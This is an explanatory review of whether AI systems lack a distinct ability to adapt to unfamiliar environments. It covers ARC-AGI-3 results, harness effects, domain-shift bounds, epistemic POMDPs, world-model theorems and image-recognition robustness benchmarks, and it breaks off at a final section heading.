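# Transfer to Novel Environments and Reasoning under Uncertainty as a Possible Separate Gap in AI Capability

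## What the claimed gap is and what would count as evidence for it

Artificial intelligence systems often do well on the kinds of problems they were trained on but badly in settings whose rules are new to them. Researchers disagree about why. Some think that adapting to an unfamiliar setting, and acting sensibly in it under uncertainty, is a separate ability that current ways of building AI do not produce. Others think the poor performance is an ordinary weakness that will disappear as systems improve, or a result of how the tests are run.

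A 2026 puzzle game from ARC-AGI-3, one of a series of tests run by the ARC Prize foundation, shows what the dispute is about. The player, a person or an AI system, sees a grid of coloured cells and a handful of buttons, with no text explaining what the buttons do or how to win. This game, labelled cd82, has a container, some paint and a target picture. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's May 2026 review of 160 recorded attempts, reports that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 had found by its fourth move that one button turned the container, and by its sixth that another dipped it in the paint. It never combined the two facts into the winning plan of pointing the container the right way and then dipping it, and it scored 0% on the game. ARC-AGI-3 scores players by how few moves they need compared with people.

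To win, the player has to see the grid and notice what a move changed. It has to explore, choosing some moves for what they will reveal rather than for immediate reward. From the results it must build a world model, an internal account of the game that predicts what an action will do. It must also work out the goal, plan a route there, and change the plan when the game behaves unexpectedly. When a harder level begins, it must apply what it learned on the last one.

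A good result at one of these steps can hide a failure at another. In the game ka59, Opus cleared the first level in 37 moves with a mistaken idea of what a click did. The second level required knowing what a click actually did, and Opus never recovered. ARC Prize reached these diagnoses by having AI coding tools compare each model's written reasoning with a known strategy for the game, and checking the findings by hand. The record of moves is therefore firmer evidence than the account of what the model "believed". The foundation meant reasoning to be the hard part, and *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) explains that it made the games turn-based so that the difficulty would not lie in perception.

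### Terms

A language model learns to predict what text comes next by training on a very large body of text. A reasoning model is a language model whose further training leads it to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Much of that training is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries something, sometimes receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat what earned the reward. To act in an environment, both kinds of model need a harness, which is software that passes the model observations, keeps its memory and carries out its actions. Scores can depend heavily on the harness.

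The training distribution is the source or rule that produced the examples a system learned from. A distribution shift is a difference between those examples and the test conditions, and test items that come from a different source or rule are out-of-distribution, or OOD. The label has no meaning without a stated training set. Language model developers seldom publish all their training data, so an outsider who calls a test OOD is usually inferring it. The opposite concern is contamination, which occurs when the training data contains test items or close copies of them.

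In a perception task, a system has to identify what is in the input, such as whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog. It does not have to act or gather more information. Transfer means using what was learned on one task to do better, or learn faster, on another.

It also matters whether uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge or from chance. A player who does not know what a button does has the first kind, called epistemic uncertainty, and may remove it by pressing the button. A gambler who knows that a die is fair cannot predict the next throw, even after watching many others. The ARC-AGI-3 games contain only epistemic uncertainty because their mechanics are deterministic, a limit that ARC Prize acknowledged in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Even a perfect score on them would not show how well a system handles chance.

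Psychologists who follow Raymond Cattell distinguish crystallised ability, which consists of knowledge and practised skill, from fluid ability, the capacity to work out something new. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019), who created the ARC tests, applied this distinction to machines. He argued that developers can give a system almost any level of skill at a given task by supplying enough built-in knowledge or training data. High skill is therefore poor evidence of a capacity to acquire new skills.

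### Three kinds of novelty

The mildest kind of novelty is a new input under the same rule. For example, a program that learned to tell cats from dogs is given photographs it has not seen. They may come from a worse camera or a different country, which makes the task harder, but the question and the right way to answer it do not change.

Tasks with a new rule are more demanding. In ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that Chollet published in 2019, each puzzle has a different rule. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, and must infer the rule that turns the left grid into the right one and apply it to a new grid. But the solver knows what kind of output to produce and can see all the evidence from the start.

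A new environment with an unknown goal, such as cd82, doesn't provide that help. The player gets evidence only by looking for it, every move counts against the player, and the player must also work out what success is.

These three kinds draw partly on a scale in Chollet's paper. The lowest level is "local generalisation", which means handling new examples from a known distribution. Next is "broad generalisation", which means handling a whole category of related tasks that the developers could not fully foresee, followed by "extreme generalisation", which extends to tasks that share only abstract features with anything the system has met. The three kinds match this scale only loosely, because Chollet ranked how wide a range a system can handle, while the kinds sort tests by what the test-taker has to find out. One of his examples of broad generalisation is a robot that enters a random kitchen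 and makes coffee, which involves a new environment but a clear goal.

Chollet also distinguished situations that are new only to the system from those that are new to both the system and its developers. This distinction now matters in practice. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could have a model invent puzzles similar to the published ones, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. If the hidden test puzzles resemble the published ones closely enough, the same puzzles that once tested a model on new rules now test it on little more than new inputs under known rules.

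### Three explanations

Chollet gives the fullest statement of the view that a separate ability is missing. He argues that when a person plays chess well, we can infer general intelligence, because the person had to use it to learn the game. We can't infer the same of a chess program, because its skill may come from its programmers' intelligence. *ARC-AGI-3* applies a version of this argument to reasoning models. It says they work where the underlying model has wide knowledge of a field and answers can be checked exactly, as in programming, whereas human reasoning is not tied to domain knowledge in this way. The paper gives no evidence for this claim about humans, and the poor play of chess beginners is a reason to doubt it, since it suggests that human reasoning also depends on knowledge of the domain.

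Lake, Ullman, Tenenbaum and Gershman reached a related position from the study of human learning. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), they contrasted recognizing patterns with building causal models, and argued that machines would need to build causal models to learn as people do.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is more specific about what is missing. He wants hybrid systems in which neural networks recognise patterns and symbolic methods, which work with explicit rules, handle planning and reasoning. In *Marcus weighs in (mostly) for LeCun*, he says a world model must hold structured, directly retrievable knowledge about things like space, time and causality. As evidence, *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* cites a Tufts University experiment with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving stacked pieces one at a time. A hybrid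 system solved the three-block version in 95% of attempts, against 34% for the best purely neural robot model. It also solved a four-block version it had not seen in 78% of attempts, while the neural models never completed it. But a symbolic planner contains a procedure that people wrote, so on Chollet's stricter standard the developers' knowledge would have to count as part of the explanation for the hybrid's better results.

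Marcus's claim is about how a system must work inside, while Chollet's is about what it can do, so a new method could satisfy Chollet. He changed his assessment in December 2024, when OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did well on ARC-AGI-1. In a statement that Willison (2024) reproduced, Chollet credited o3 with "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models".

The opposing view is that scale and general methods are enough. Its best-known text is Rich Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson". Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* summarizes the lesson as the claim that general, brute-force computation usually works better than attempts to recreate human thinking. Kaplan and colleagues gave the view quantitative support in 2020 with their scaling laws, which describe how a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as its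 size, data and computing power grow. In R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, OpenAI president Greg Brockman offered an explanation for why the benefits extend beyond prediction error. He said that a model with better initial training makes fewer mistakes when it later tries out ideas and learns from its errors, so every subsequent stage gets easier.

Marcus replied in the same article that scaling laws are only empirical observations, like Moore's law about computer chips. The argument has a further gap, because the laws concern error in predicting text, and reducing that error does not by itself establish competent behaviour in a game nobody has described. Sutton does not fit neatly in this camp, because his lesson favours general methods of learning and search, not language models in particular, and Marcus lists him among the people who doubt such models.

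An older exchange shows how hard it is to settle the matter by pointing to progress, since both sides could accept every score and still disagree. *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, observed that later versions of GPT had fixed most of the flaws on Marcus's lists. Marcus granted that the chance of a correct answer on any given example had probably gone up, but he saw no reason to think that the underlying problem had gone away.

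The third explanation is that much of the measured gap is an artefact of memory, interface or scoring. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (29 July 2026) makes this case for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 even though, by the company's account, it had solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics. OpenAI attributed much of the low score to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after each move. The model therefore had to interpret the game afresh every turn from only a record of moves and brief notes. Once the history grew long, the harness dropped the oldest moves as well. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, a method called "compaction". The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

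OpenAI has an obvious interest in this finding and ran the comparison itself, on games that anyone can inspect, but the direction of the result is still credible. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet regards general-purpose settings as fair if they are open to all customers and were not developed for the benchmark. OpenAI also did not claim that the settings explained everything. It estimated the average human tester's score at 48%, still above the improved 38.3%. Scoring can also widen a gap, because ARC-AGI-3 squares the ratio of human to AI moves. A system that needs ten times as many moves as a person earns 1% for the level, not 10%.

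### What each explanation predicts

The claim is that models lack an ability and that this ability is separate from their others. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic above 97% on ARC-AGI-3, so the best systems no longer lack whatever that test measures. The ability could still be separate, meaning that it improves at different times and for different reasons from models' other abilities. The explanations differ on four questions about this separateness.

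| Question | A separate ability is missing | Scale and general methods supply it | The setup produces much of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does strong perception coexist with weak adaptation? | Yes, and better perception does not close the distance | For a time, until more capable models improve at both | Mainly where the setup withholds memory or presents input badly |
| Does scale help? | Little, without a new mechanism | Yes, and fairly steadily | Less than better settings do |
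| Does the gap survive fixes to memory and input format? | Yes | Yes, but it shrinks with each generation | No, or only a small part does |
| Do gains on one novel test carry to another? | No, if they come from practice on that kind of test | Yes | Yes, where the same fix applies |

An early test with Duke University offers suggestive evidence about perception. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game known in advance, using a handcrafted harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. A model that could not read the grid would not have reached 97.1%. But the harness included some of its makers' strategy, and two games are a very small sample. The result is evidence against bad input format as the whole explanation, but it does not show which of the other two is right.

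The prediction about scale depends on what "scale" means. In December 2024, Chollet reported that ARC-AGI-1 scores had risen from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024, while models grew enormously. Then o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. This history favours Chollet if scale means more initial training, but if it also includes computation during the test, a follower of Sutton can cite o3's jump as support too. To learn whether size or training method caused the improvement, the two camps would have to vary one while holding the other fixed.

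GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, leaves a similar ambiguity. While playing ARC-AGI-3, it wrote itself notes in an algebraic shorthand that recorded objects, rules and plans. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, felt vindicated that an OpenAI product was building symbolic world models, and said the key open question was how robust that capability is. He also complained that little is public about how the system works. Until more is disclosed, a defender of scale can still argue that a general-purpose model developed the shorthand without anyone adding a symbolic component.

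Astra's scores show why fixes to memory are not a clean test of the claimed gap. It reached 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9% with one that preserves its hidden reasoning and compacts long histories. The second harness may have removed an obstacle, but if deciding what to remember is part of coping with a new environment, it also did part of the task being tested. ARC Prize now reports both figures as answers to different questions. The artefact explanation does not easily account for Astra's 62.7% under the Standard harness, which is well above the 38.3% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored with the improved settings. The sets of games differ, but the public set had been the easier one for Sol, so settings alone are unlikely to account for the rise.

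The most direct way to test the suspicion that developers have trained models to be good at only one kind of puzzle is to check whether gains carry over to other puzzles. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, up from the previous record of 7.8%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that it improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness, a private collection of interactive puzzle games that Guanghan Ning maintains. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a Witness puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning considers this consistent with training on puzzles of the same genre, though his test cannot show what Anthropic trained on.

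Skill on one test can also fail to carry over to another by the same designers. In ARC Prize's November list, Thinking Machines' model Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor to the 2019 puzzles, but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Being able to infer a rule from examples evidently does not guarantee success in a game where the player must first find the evidence. The list omits which harness produced the lower score, so lost memory may explain part of the difference.

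## What theory says about acting in environments never trained on

The theory of distribution shift is most complete for prediction, where a system answers each input and its answers don't affect what comes next. Acting in an unfamiliar environment adds the problem that the system may have to change its behaviour as it goes.

### Prediction under distribution shift

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied programs that sort inputs into two classes. One of their examples is a spam filter that learns from one group's email (the source) and must then work for a new user (the target). They proved a limit on the filter's error rate for the new user:

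target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ

The source error is the share of the old mail that the filter gets wrong. The divergence measures how much the two collections of mail differ in ways this kind of filter can detect. Any two filters that the learning method could produce may disagree more often on one collection than on the other. The divergence is twice the largest such difference in disagreement rate, over all pairs of filters. Researchers can estimate it without labelling any of the new user's mail, because it does not depend on which filter is right. The full theorem adds an allowance for the error in estimating the divergence from a limited sample.

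The last term, λ, is the lowest total error any single filter can have, adding its error on the old mail to its error on the new.

Suppose the trained filter gets 2% of the old mail wrong, the best joint filter gets 1% of each collection wrong, and the rate at which the two filters disagree changes by at most 5 percentage points from the old mail to the new. The filters can disagree on at most 3% of the old mail, so they disagree on at most 8% of the new. Since the joint filter is wrong on 1% of the new mail, the trained filter is wrong on at most 9%. The proof follows the same steps.

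If the new user wants newsletters and the old users marked them as spam, no single filter suits everyone and λ is large. Training on more of the old users' mail will not help, even if the two collections of mail look identical. The bound is therefore useful mainly when the inputs are new but the labelling rule stays the same. It also can't be used to detect a change in the rule in advance, because measuring λ takes labelled examples from the target.

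The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready developed in the 1990s, show that all learning methods do equally well on unseen cases when averaged over every possible rule with equal weight. Suppose each of four buttons is either safe or harmful, and all 16 combinations are equally likely. A player who has tested three buttons has learned nothing about the fourth, which is safe in one of the two remaining combinations. The theorems can therefore seem to rule out success under new rules altogether.

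But in the real world, some rules are more likely than others. Buttons that look alike often do similar things, and a method that expects this will do better than one that doesn't. Chollet similarly distinguishes "any task at all", which the theorems assume, from the tasks that anyone could practically tackle in our universe. The theorems still imply that success in an unfamiliar environment depends on assumptions that happen to suit it. A test of adaptation therefore always partly tests whether the system's assumptions match those of the test's designers.

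### Acting without knowing which environment one is in

Ben-David and colleagues assume that the examples arrive independently of the answers. This assumption fails for an agent, a system that chooses actions, because its actions affect what it sees next.

The usual mathematical model of an agent's situation is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, rewards and the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action. Nothing earlier than the current state matters, so an agent that sees the full state needs no memory. At least one of its best policies (rules for choosing actions) always chooses the same action in the same state.

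In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent sees only an observation, which several states may share. For example, a robot in a building with identical corridors cannot tell where it is from its current camera image alone, so it also has to use its past observations and actions. The standard method is to keep a belief, which is a probability for each possible state, and update it after every observation.

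In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argued that a reinforcement learning (RL) agent in an unseen environment cannot observe the full state, even when the screen shows everything. After training, many environments are still consistent with the agent's experience, and it cannot tell which of them it has entered. Ghosh and colleagues treat the identity of the environment as a hidden part of the state and call the result an epistemic POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process). Each episode takes place in one environment, drawn at random from the candidates. If the candidates have the right probabilities, an agent's average score in this model equals its expected score in the new environment, so the same policy is best for both.

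For example, an agent stands at a fork in a building it has never entered. The exit is on the left in 60% of buildings and on the right in the other 40%. Each try takes one step, and after a wrong try the agent returns to the fork, which looks exactly as it did before.

With only one try, the agent should go left, which is correct 60% of the time. With unlimited tries, an agent that always goes left never gets out of 40% of the buildings. An agent without memory does better to choose at random. If it goes left with probability p each time, it needs on average 1/p tries when the exit is on the left and 1/(1 − p) when it is on the right. The overall average is 0.6/p + 0.4/(1 − p), which is lowest, at about 1.98 tries, when p is about 0.55. This agrees with a rule that Ghosh and colleagues derived for such problems, which is to choose each option with a probability proportional to the square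 root of the chance that it is correct.

An agent that remembers its first try goes left, then right if that fails. It needs one try in 60% of buildings and two in the other 40%, an average of 1.4. Memory is useful here only because the fork looks the same after a failure. If a door stayed visibly open after a wrong try, an agent without memory could do just as well.

Ghosh and colleagues found the same pattern in an experiment with pictures of clothing. The agent had to name the item, lost a point for each wrong answer and kept guessing until it was right. An agent trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm kept repeating its first answer to a new picture when that answer was wrong. Two variants did as well as this agent in training and better on new pictures. One guessed at random after a first mistake, and the other worked down its list from the most likely answer to the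 least.

The best policy for a new environment can even be one that training discourages. In another of their examples, a robot zookeeper has to find the otters. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a map. In the zoos where it trained, the map works better because the robot has learned to read those maps perfectly. But if it would misread more than 5% of new maps, it should look through the windows in a new zoo. Ghosh and colleagues proved that a policy that is best in one of the candidate environments, or even in many of them, can do arbitrarily worse across all of them than one that allows for the uncertainty. Adding random behaviour does not reliably fix this, since the right amount of randomness depends on what the agent is unsure about.

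The exception is when one policy is best in every candidate environment, because the agent can then follow it without finding out which environment it is in. The argument also assumes a list of candidates with sensible probabilities, and a strange enough environment may not be on it. Even with such a list, only the simplest problems can be solved exactly. The researchers' approximation trains several policies on overlapping sets of levels and penalises disagreement between them. It beat a standard method on three of four video games from the Procgen suite.

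### Chollet's measure of learning efficiency

Ghosh and colleagues describe the best behaviour for a given state of uncertainty. Chollet was after a different quantity, the efficiency with which a system turns limited information into skill. His 2019 definition of intelligence gives each task a score that is roughly

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and averages it over a chosen range of tasks, with more weight on those that the evaluator values more.

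Chollet defines the last three quantities by the lengths of computer programs, starting from the shortest program that does well enough on the test. The system's priors are the share of that program's information that the system holds before training. Experience is the relevant new information it receives during training, measured on the same scale. A repeated lesson counts against a system only if the system learns slowly enough to still need it.

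Generalisation difficulty is the share of the test program that someone would still have to write if they already had the system in its starting state and the shortest program that handles the training examples perfectly. It is zero if the training program already passes the test. If two systems reach the same skill on equally difficult tasks, and one uses twice as much prior knowledge and experience combined, it scores half as much.

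Chollet gives an example of why the simplest rule that fits the past may be a poor guide. A learner sees two points on a line, −0.75 labeled "false" and 0.15 labeled "true". The short rule "true if above zero" fits both, but it fails when a new point, −0.1, turns out to be "true". A longer program that stores the old points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. The example shows that keeping information that seems useless can help, but not that it usually does, since the short rule would have been right and the longer program wrong if −0.1 had been "false".

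Chollet's scale of local, broad and extreme generalisation also has a lowest category, for programs that face no uncertainty. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible position does not generalise at all in Chollet's sense, however well it plays. He classes tests on unseen levels of a known game as local generalisation, the next category up. The argument from Ghosh and colleagues applies to these tests, because it holds even when the new environments come from the same distribution as the training ones. An agent may therefore have to adapt even in an environment that is only slightly new to it, and success there is not evidence of broad generalisation.

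Chollet's measure is hard to apply in practice because nobody can compute it. It depends on the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, and a standard result in algorithmic information theory is that no algorithm can find this length for every output. Any program that produces the output sets an upper limit on the shortest length, but upper limits on the separate terms do not limit the final value, because the measure divides differences between such lengths by one another. Chollet wrote of optimising "a computable approximation" of the formula. For a commercial language model, an outsider would also need to know what information the model held at the start, which is hard to establish when the training data is undisclosed.

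In practice, researchers use tests as substitutes for the measure, and these may capture something narrower. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions of artificial general intelligence, raises the concern that Chollet's approach measures aptitude at one class of abstract puzzle. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a sympathetic commentary, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. Chollet did not claim that it does, and offered his definition as a useful one among many. The concern about puzzles matters more here, because ARC-AGI-3 counts a player's moves, which are at best a rough measure of experience, and does not adjust for priors.

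### Whether an adaptive agent needs a world model

The agent at the fork must track one unknown fact. In a richer environment it must anticipate the effects of many different actions, and researchers have long disagreed about whether this requires a world model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that an agent can behave intelligently by sensing and reacting, without an internal model. Two theorems from Google DeepMind count against his view, within limits.

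Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that if an agent keeps its regret low under a large enough set of changes to a world of linked causes and effects, its decisions contain an approximate causal model of that world. Regret is the difference between the agent's expected payoff and the best expected payoff it could have had. In their example, a doctor moves to a ward where all the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. To make good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another.

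The proof gives a method for extracting the causal model from the agent's decisions. An experimenter applies various changes to the environment, alone and in random mixtures, and records the mixtures at which the agent's preferred decision switches. These switching points depend on the probabilities that govern the environment, so with enough of them the experimenter can work out those probabilities. The extracted model is exact if the agent is perfect, and otherwise is an approximation that may miss weak causal links.

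The assumptions are demanding. The agent must cope with changes to every variable in the environment, and its decisions must not affect anything in the environment that its payoff depends on. The second condition can hold for reading a medical scan but not for playing a game, where every move changes the position. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases, but their proof does not cover them. They also assume that the agent knows which change has occurred. This makes the task easier, so an agent that has to find out for itself still needs at least the knowledge they show to be necessary.

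This theorem does not separate recognition from adaptation, because a classifier that must cope with every shift in its inputs and labels also needs causal knowledge. For instance, it may need to know whether a disease causes the features in a scan or the features cause the disease, and examples of the two occurring together are generally not enough to determine this.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) covers agents whose actions change the world. The agent receives multi-step goals and must come reasonably close to the best achievable success rate on each one. To find out what the agent has learned about a button, for example, the experimenter offers it a choice between two goals, such as making the button work at most seven times in ten presses or more than seven times. The agent's choice shows which outcome it treats as more likely. Repeating the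 question with other numbers reveals its estimate of how often the button works.

If the true probability of some result is P, the agent can handle goals of up to n steps, and its success rate falls short of the best possible by at most a fraction δ, then the error in the recovered probability is no more than

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a button that works half the time and an agent with a δ of 10%, the error is at most about 0.11 when n is 51, and about 0.05 when n is 201. Longer goals require a more accurate model, but goals that the agent must achieve with its next action require none, because an agent can be perfect at all of them even if nothing about the probabilities can be inferred from its choices.

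Richens and colleagues also tested the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions, but the recovered models were still accurate on average when the agents did well on most long goals. This makes it more credible that the result applies to imperfect systems, though the test environment was tiny.

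The theorem still has strict conditions. The environment must be finite and fully visible, its rules must not change, and every state must be reachable from every other, which excludes a game with irreversible moves unless the player can restart. More importantly for the claimed gap, the theorem applies to an agent that is already competent at many goals. It implies that such an agent has learned how its environment works, but does not establish how quickly the agent learned this or whether it could do the same in another environment. Richens and colleagues distinguish new goals from new environments, and argue that coping with new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than coping with new goals.

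*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) loosens some of the conditions. Its proofs require good performance only on average and allow agents that act partly at random. The proofs treat each prediction as a bet. If one option succeeds 80% of the time and the other 20%, an agent that picks the worse option in a fifth of cases succeeds 68% of the time, which is 15% below the best possible rate. A small average shortfall therefore limits how often the agent can bet wrongly, so it must be able to distinguish situations that call for different bets.

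Nayebi also covers agents that cannot see the full state. For these agents, good performance no longer guarantees that anyone can recover the environment's hidden workings from the agent's choices. But the agent still needs a memory that distinguishes between histories that lead to different futures, such as "no try yet" and "left has failed" at the fork. The results apply only to distinctions that the tasks test, so a high score on a set of games is no evidence that an agent has modelled anything the games did not require.

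These theorems support Marcus's view that broad competence requires a world model, but not his further claim that the model must hold structured, directly retrievable knowledge. The information could be spread across the weights of a neural network, and Richens and colleagues caution that they have shown only that it is present, not that the agent uses it to plan. The disagreement is also partly about terminology, since researchers apply "world model" to everything from video generators to learned simulators, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out.

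### What follows for current systems

Adapting is formally a different problem from recognising. If the agent gets only one try at the fork, its best policy is a fixed response to what it sees. If it gets several tries, it has to use what happened earlier to match the average of 1.4, because no fixed response to the current view can.

This does not show that current systems fail to adapt. The agent in the clothing experiment kept repeating its wrong answer because the researchers had set up the problem without giving it a memory of its earlier guesses. A language model whose harness gives it a record of its moves has the information it needs to turn right once turning left has failed. It can do so without any change to its weights, which is one form of test-time adaptation (changing behaviour during the test itself). Reinforcement learning across many such buildings would reward this behaviour.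 Experiments are needed to determine how far the behaviour would then extend to environments unlike those in training.

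## How accuracy under changed conditions is measured in recognition tasks

Much of the evidence about distribution shift comes from image recognition. Because this task requires perception but not action, models' errors on it provide a baseline for judging systems that must also act. If models also do badly on unfamiliar photographs, a poor score in an unfamiliar game is not in itself evidence that a separate ability is missing.

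Most of this work starts from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The usual training set has about 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes, such as "payphone" and "rocking chair". Researchers measure a model's accuracy on a standard test set of similar images, and then on a second set that differs in some way.

### Ways of changing the test

The simplest method is to corrupt the images. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies noise, blur, simulated fog and other corruptions to ImageNet photographs. Networks became much more accurate between AlexNet (2012) and ResNet (2015), but their robustness to corruption relative to that accuracy hardly changed. Critics quoted in *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) object that the test treats every corruption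 as new to the model, even one it has already seen many times. A model used with a dirty camera lens, for example, would have the chance to adapt.

Another approach is to collect the test set again. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) introduced ImageNetV2, which was built by following the original procedure as closely as possible, but accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The models kept almost the same ranking, which suggested that they had not simply become tuned to the old test. The paper attributed the drop to slightly harder images. But *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) points out that people do about equally well on both sets, so the new images seem to be harder mainly for machines.

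ObjectNet changes pose and background, for example by showing a chair on its side or from an odd angle. It has 50,000 images in 313 categories, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet's. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) reports that accuracy drops by about 40–45%. A reanalysis, *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), objects that the images show cluttered scenes with several objects, so pose and background may not explain the whole drop. Some labels are also doubtful, though Taori and colleagues note that a substantial drop remains after allowing for them.

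*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects datasets from practical applications in which the test data differ from the training data. In one, Camelyon17, a model learns to detect tumours in tissue samples from several hospitals and is tested on samples from a new hospital that stains and photographs tissue differently. In another, a model is trained on satellite images from 2002 to 2013, tested on images from 2016 to 2018, and scored on the region of the world where it does worst.

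In leave-one-domain-out testing, a model might be trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons, then tested on sketches. For *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) built DomainBed, a testbed of this kind with seven datasets, and compared nine training methods, several of them designed for unfamiliar domains. Plain training, which pools all the examples and minimises the average error, matched the best published results when carefully implemented. They also argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing which trained version of a model to keep. A researcher who picks the version that does best on the sketches has used information that would not be available in practice.

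A model can pass all these tests by giving a fixed response to each picture. The tumour detector, for example, cannot ask for another sample, and its task never changes. Passing is therefore no evidence that a model can explore, infer a goal or change a plan. Failure is better evidence of how a model would act, because a model that misreads the screen in a game will also misjudge the effects of its moves.

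### Accuracy on the line

A model that does better on shifted images may be better at recognising images in general. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared accuracy on standard and shifted data across more than 3,000 models, from simple classical methods to modern neural networks. When the two accuracies were plotted against each other, the points often lay close to a straight line. For 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNetV2, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation. The fit was nearly as good for the satellite images, at 98.4%. Increasing model size, training time or the amount of data from the same source moved models along the line but not above it.

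The line is straightest on a scale that stretches the differences near 0% and 100%. Miller and colleagues showed how it could arise in a simplified case with two classes, each a cloud of points, and a classifier that draws a flat boundary between them. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and also displaces them in a random direction. If each point has many dimensions, the random displacement hardly matters, and

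Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(standard accuracy)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy into the number of standard deviations between a cloud's centre and the boundary. An accuracy of 84.1% corresponds to one standard deviation and 97.7% to two. If α/γ is 0.7, these become 0.7 and 1.4 standard deviations, or accuracies of 75.8% and 91.9%, so the better model's lead grows from 13.6 points to 16.1. Leads also grew on ImageNetV2, where each point gained on the old test came with a gain of more than a point on the new one. The domain-adaptation bound of Ben-David and colleagues limits how far the two accuracies can differ but does not predict a line.

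Taori and colleagues had already used such a line to define effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy on shifted data minus the accuracy that the line predicts from its score on standard data. In an invented example, a model scores 80% on standard data, and the line predicts 68% on shifted data. If the model actually scores 75%, its effective robustness is 7 points. It still loses 5 points under the shift, but an ordinary model with the same standard accuracy would have lost 12.

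High effective robustness is not always useful, because a change to a model can raise it by lowering standard accuracy. Taori and colleagues found that models trained to resist deliberate tampering had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test using neighbouring video frames. But among those based on ResNet-50, a common network, accuracy on the shifted frames was on average 8.5 points lower than without that training.

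"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" tested 204 models under 213 conditions and found that most techniques for increasing robustness did not improve it on natural shifts such as ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. Resistance to artificial corruptions seldom carried over to these shifts. Only training on larger and more varied data helped with several of them, but not reliably. Of two models trained on the same 300 million Google images, one had an effective robustness (accuracy under a shift beyond what its standard accuracy predicts) of 1.1 percentage points and the other −0.2.

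### Exceptions to the line

The hospital test does not follow this pattern. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on samples from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95% at the new one. A hospital that chose its software by standard accuracy could therefore get a program that does no better than chance.

The line also fit poorly for random noise on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, where it explained only 44% of the variation. It explained 93% when the researchers gave the noise the same statistical structure as the images. This agrees with their simplified model, in which the line depends on the shift scaling the spread of the data equally in all directions.

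Models with higher standard accuracy can even do worse under a shift. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found this on several real datasets and warned that researchers who keep only the models with the best standard accuracy will never see it. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) identifies wrong labels combined with misleading cues as one cause. For example, if colour usually goes with a certain digit in training but not in the test, a model that relies on colour will do badly on the test. The two accuracies still rose together when few labels were wrong, but moved in opposite directions when many were. Stopping training before the models had memorised the wrong labels restored the usual pattern.

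### What broad image-text training changed

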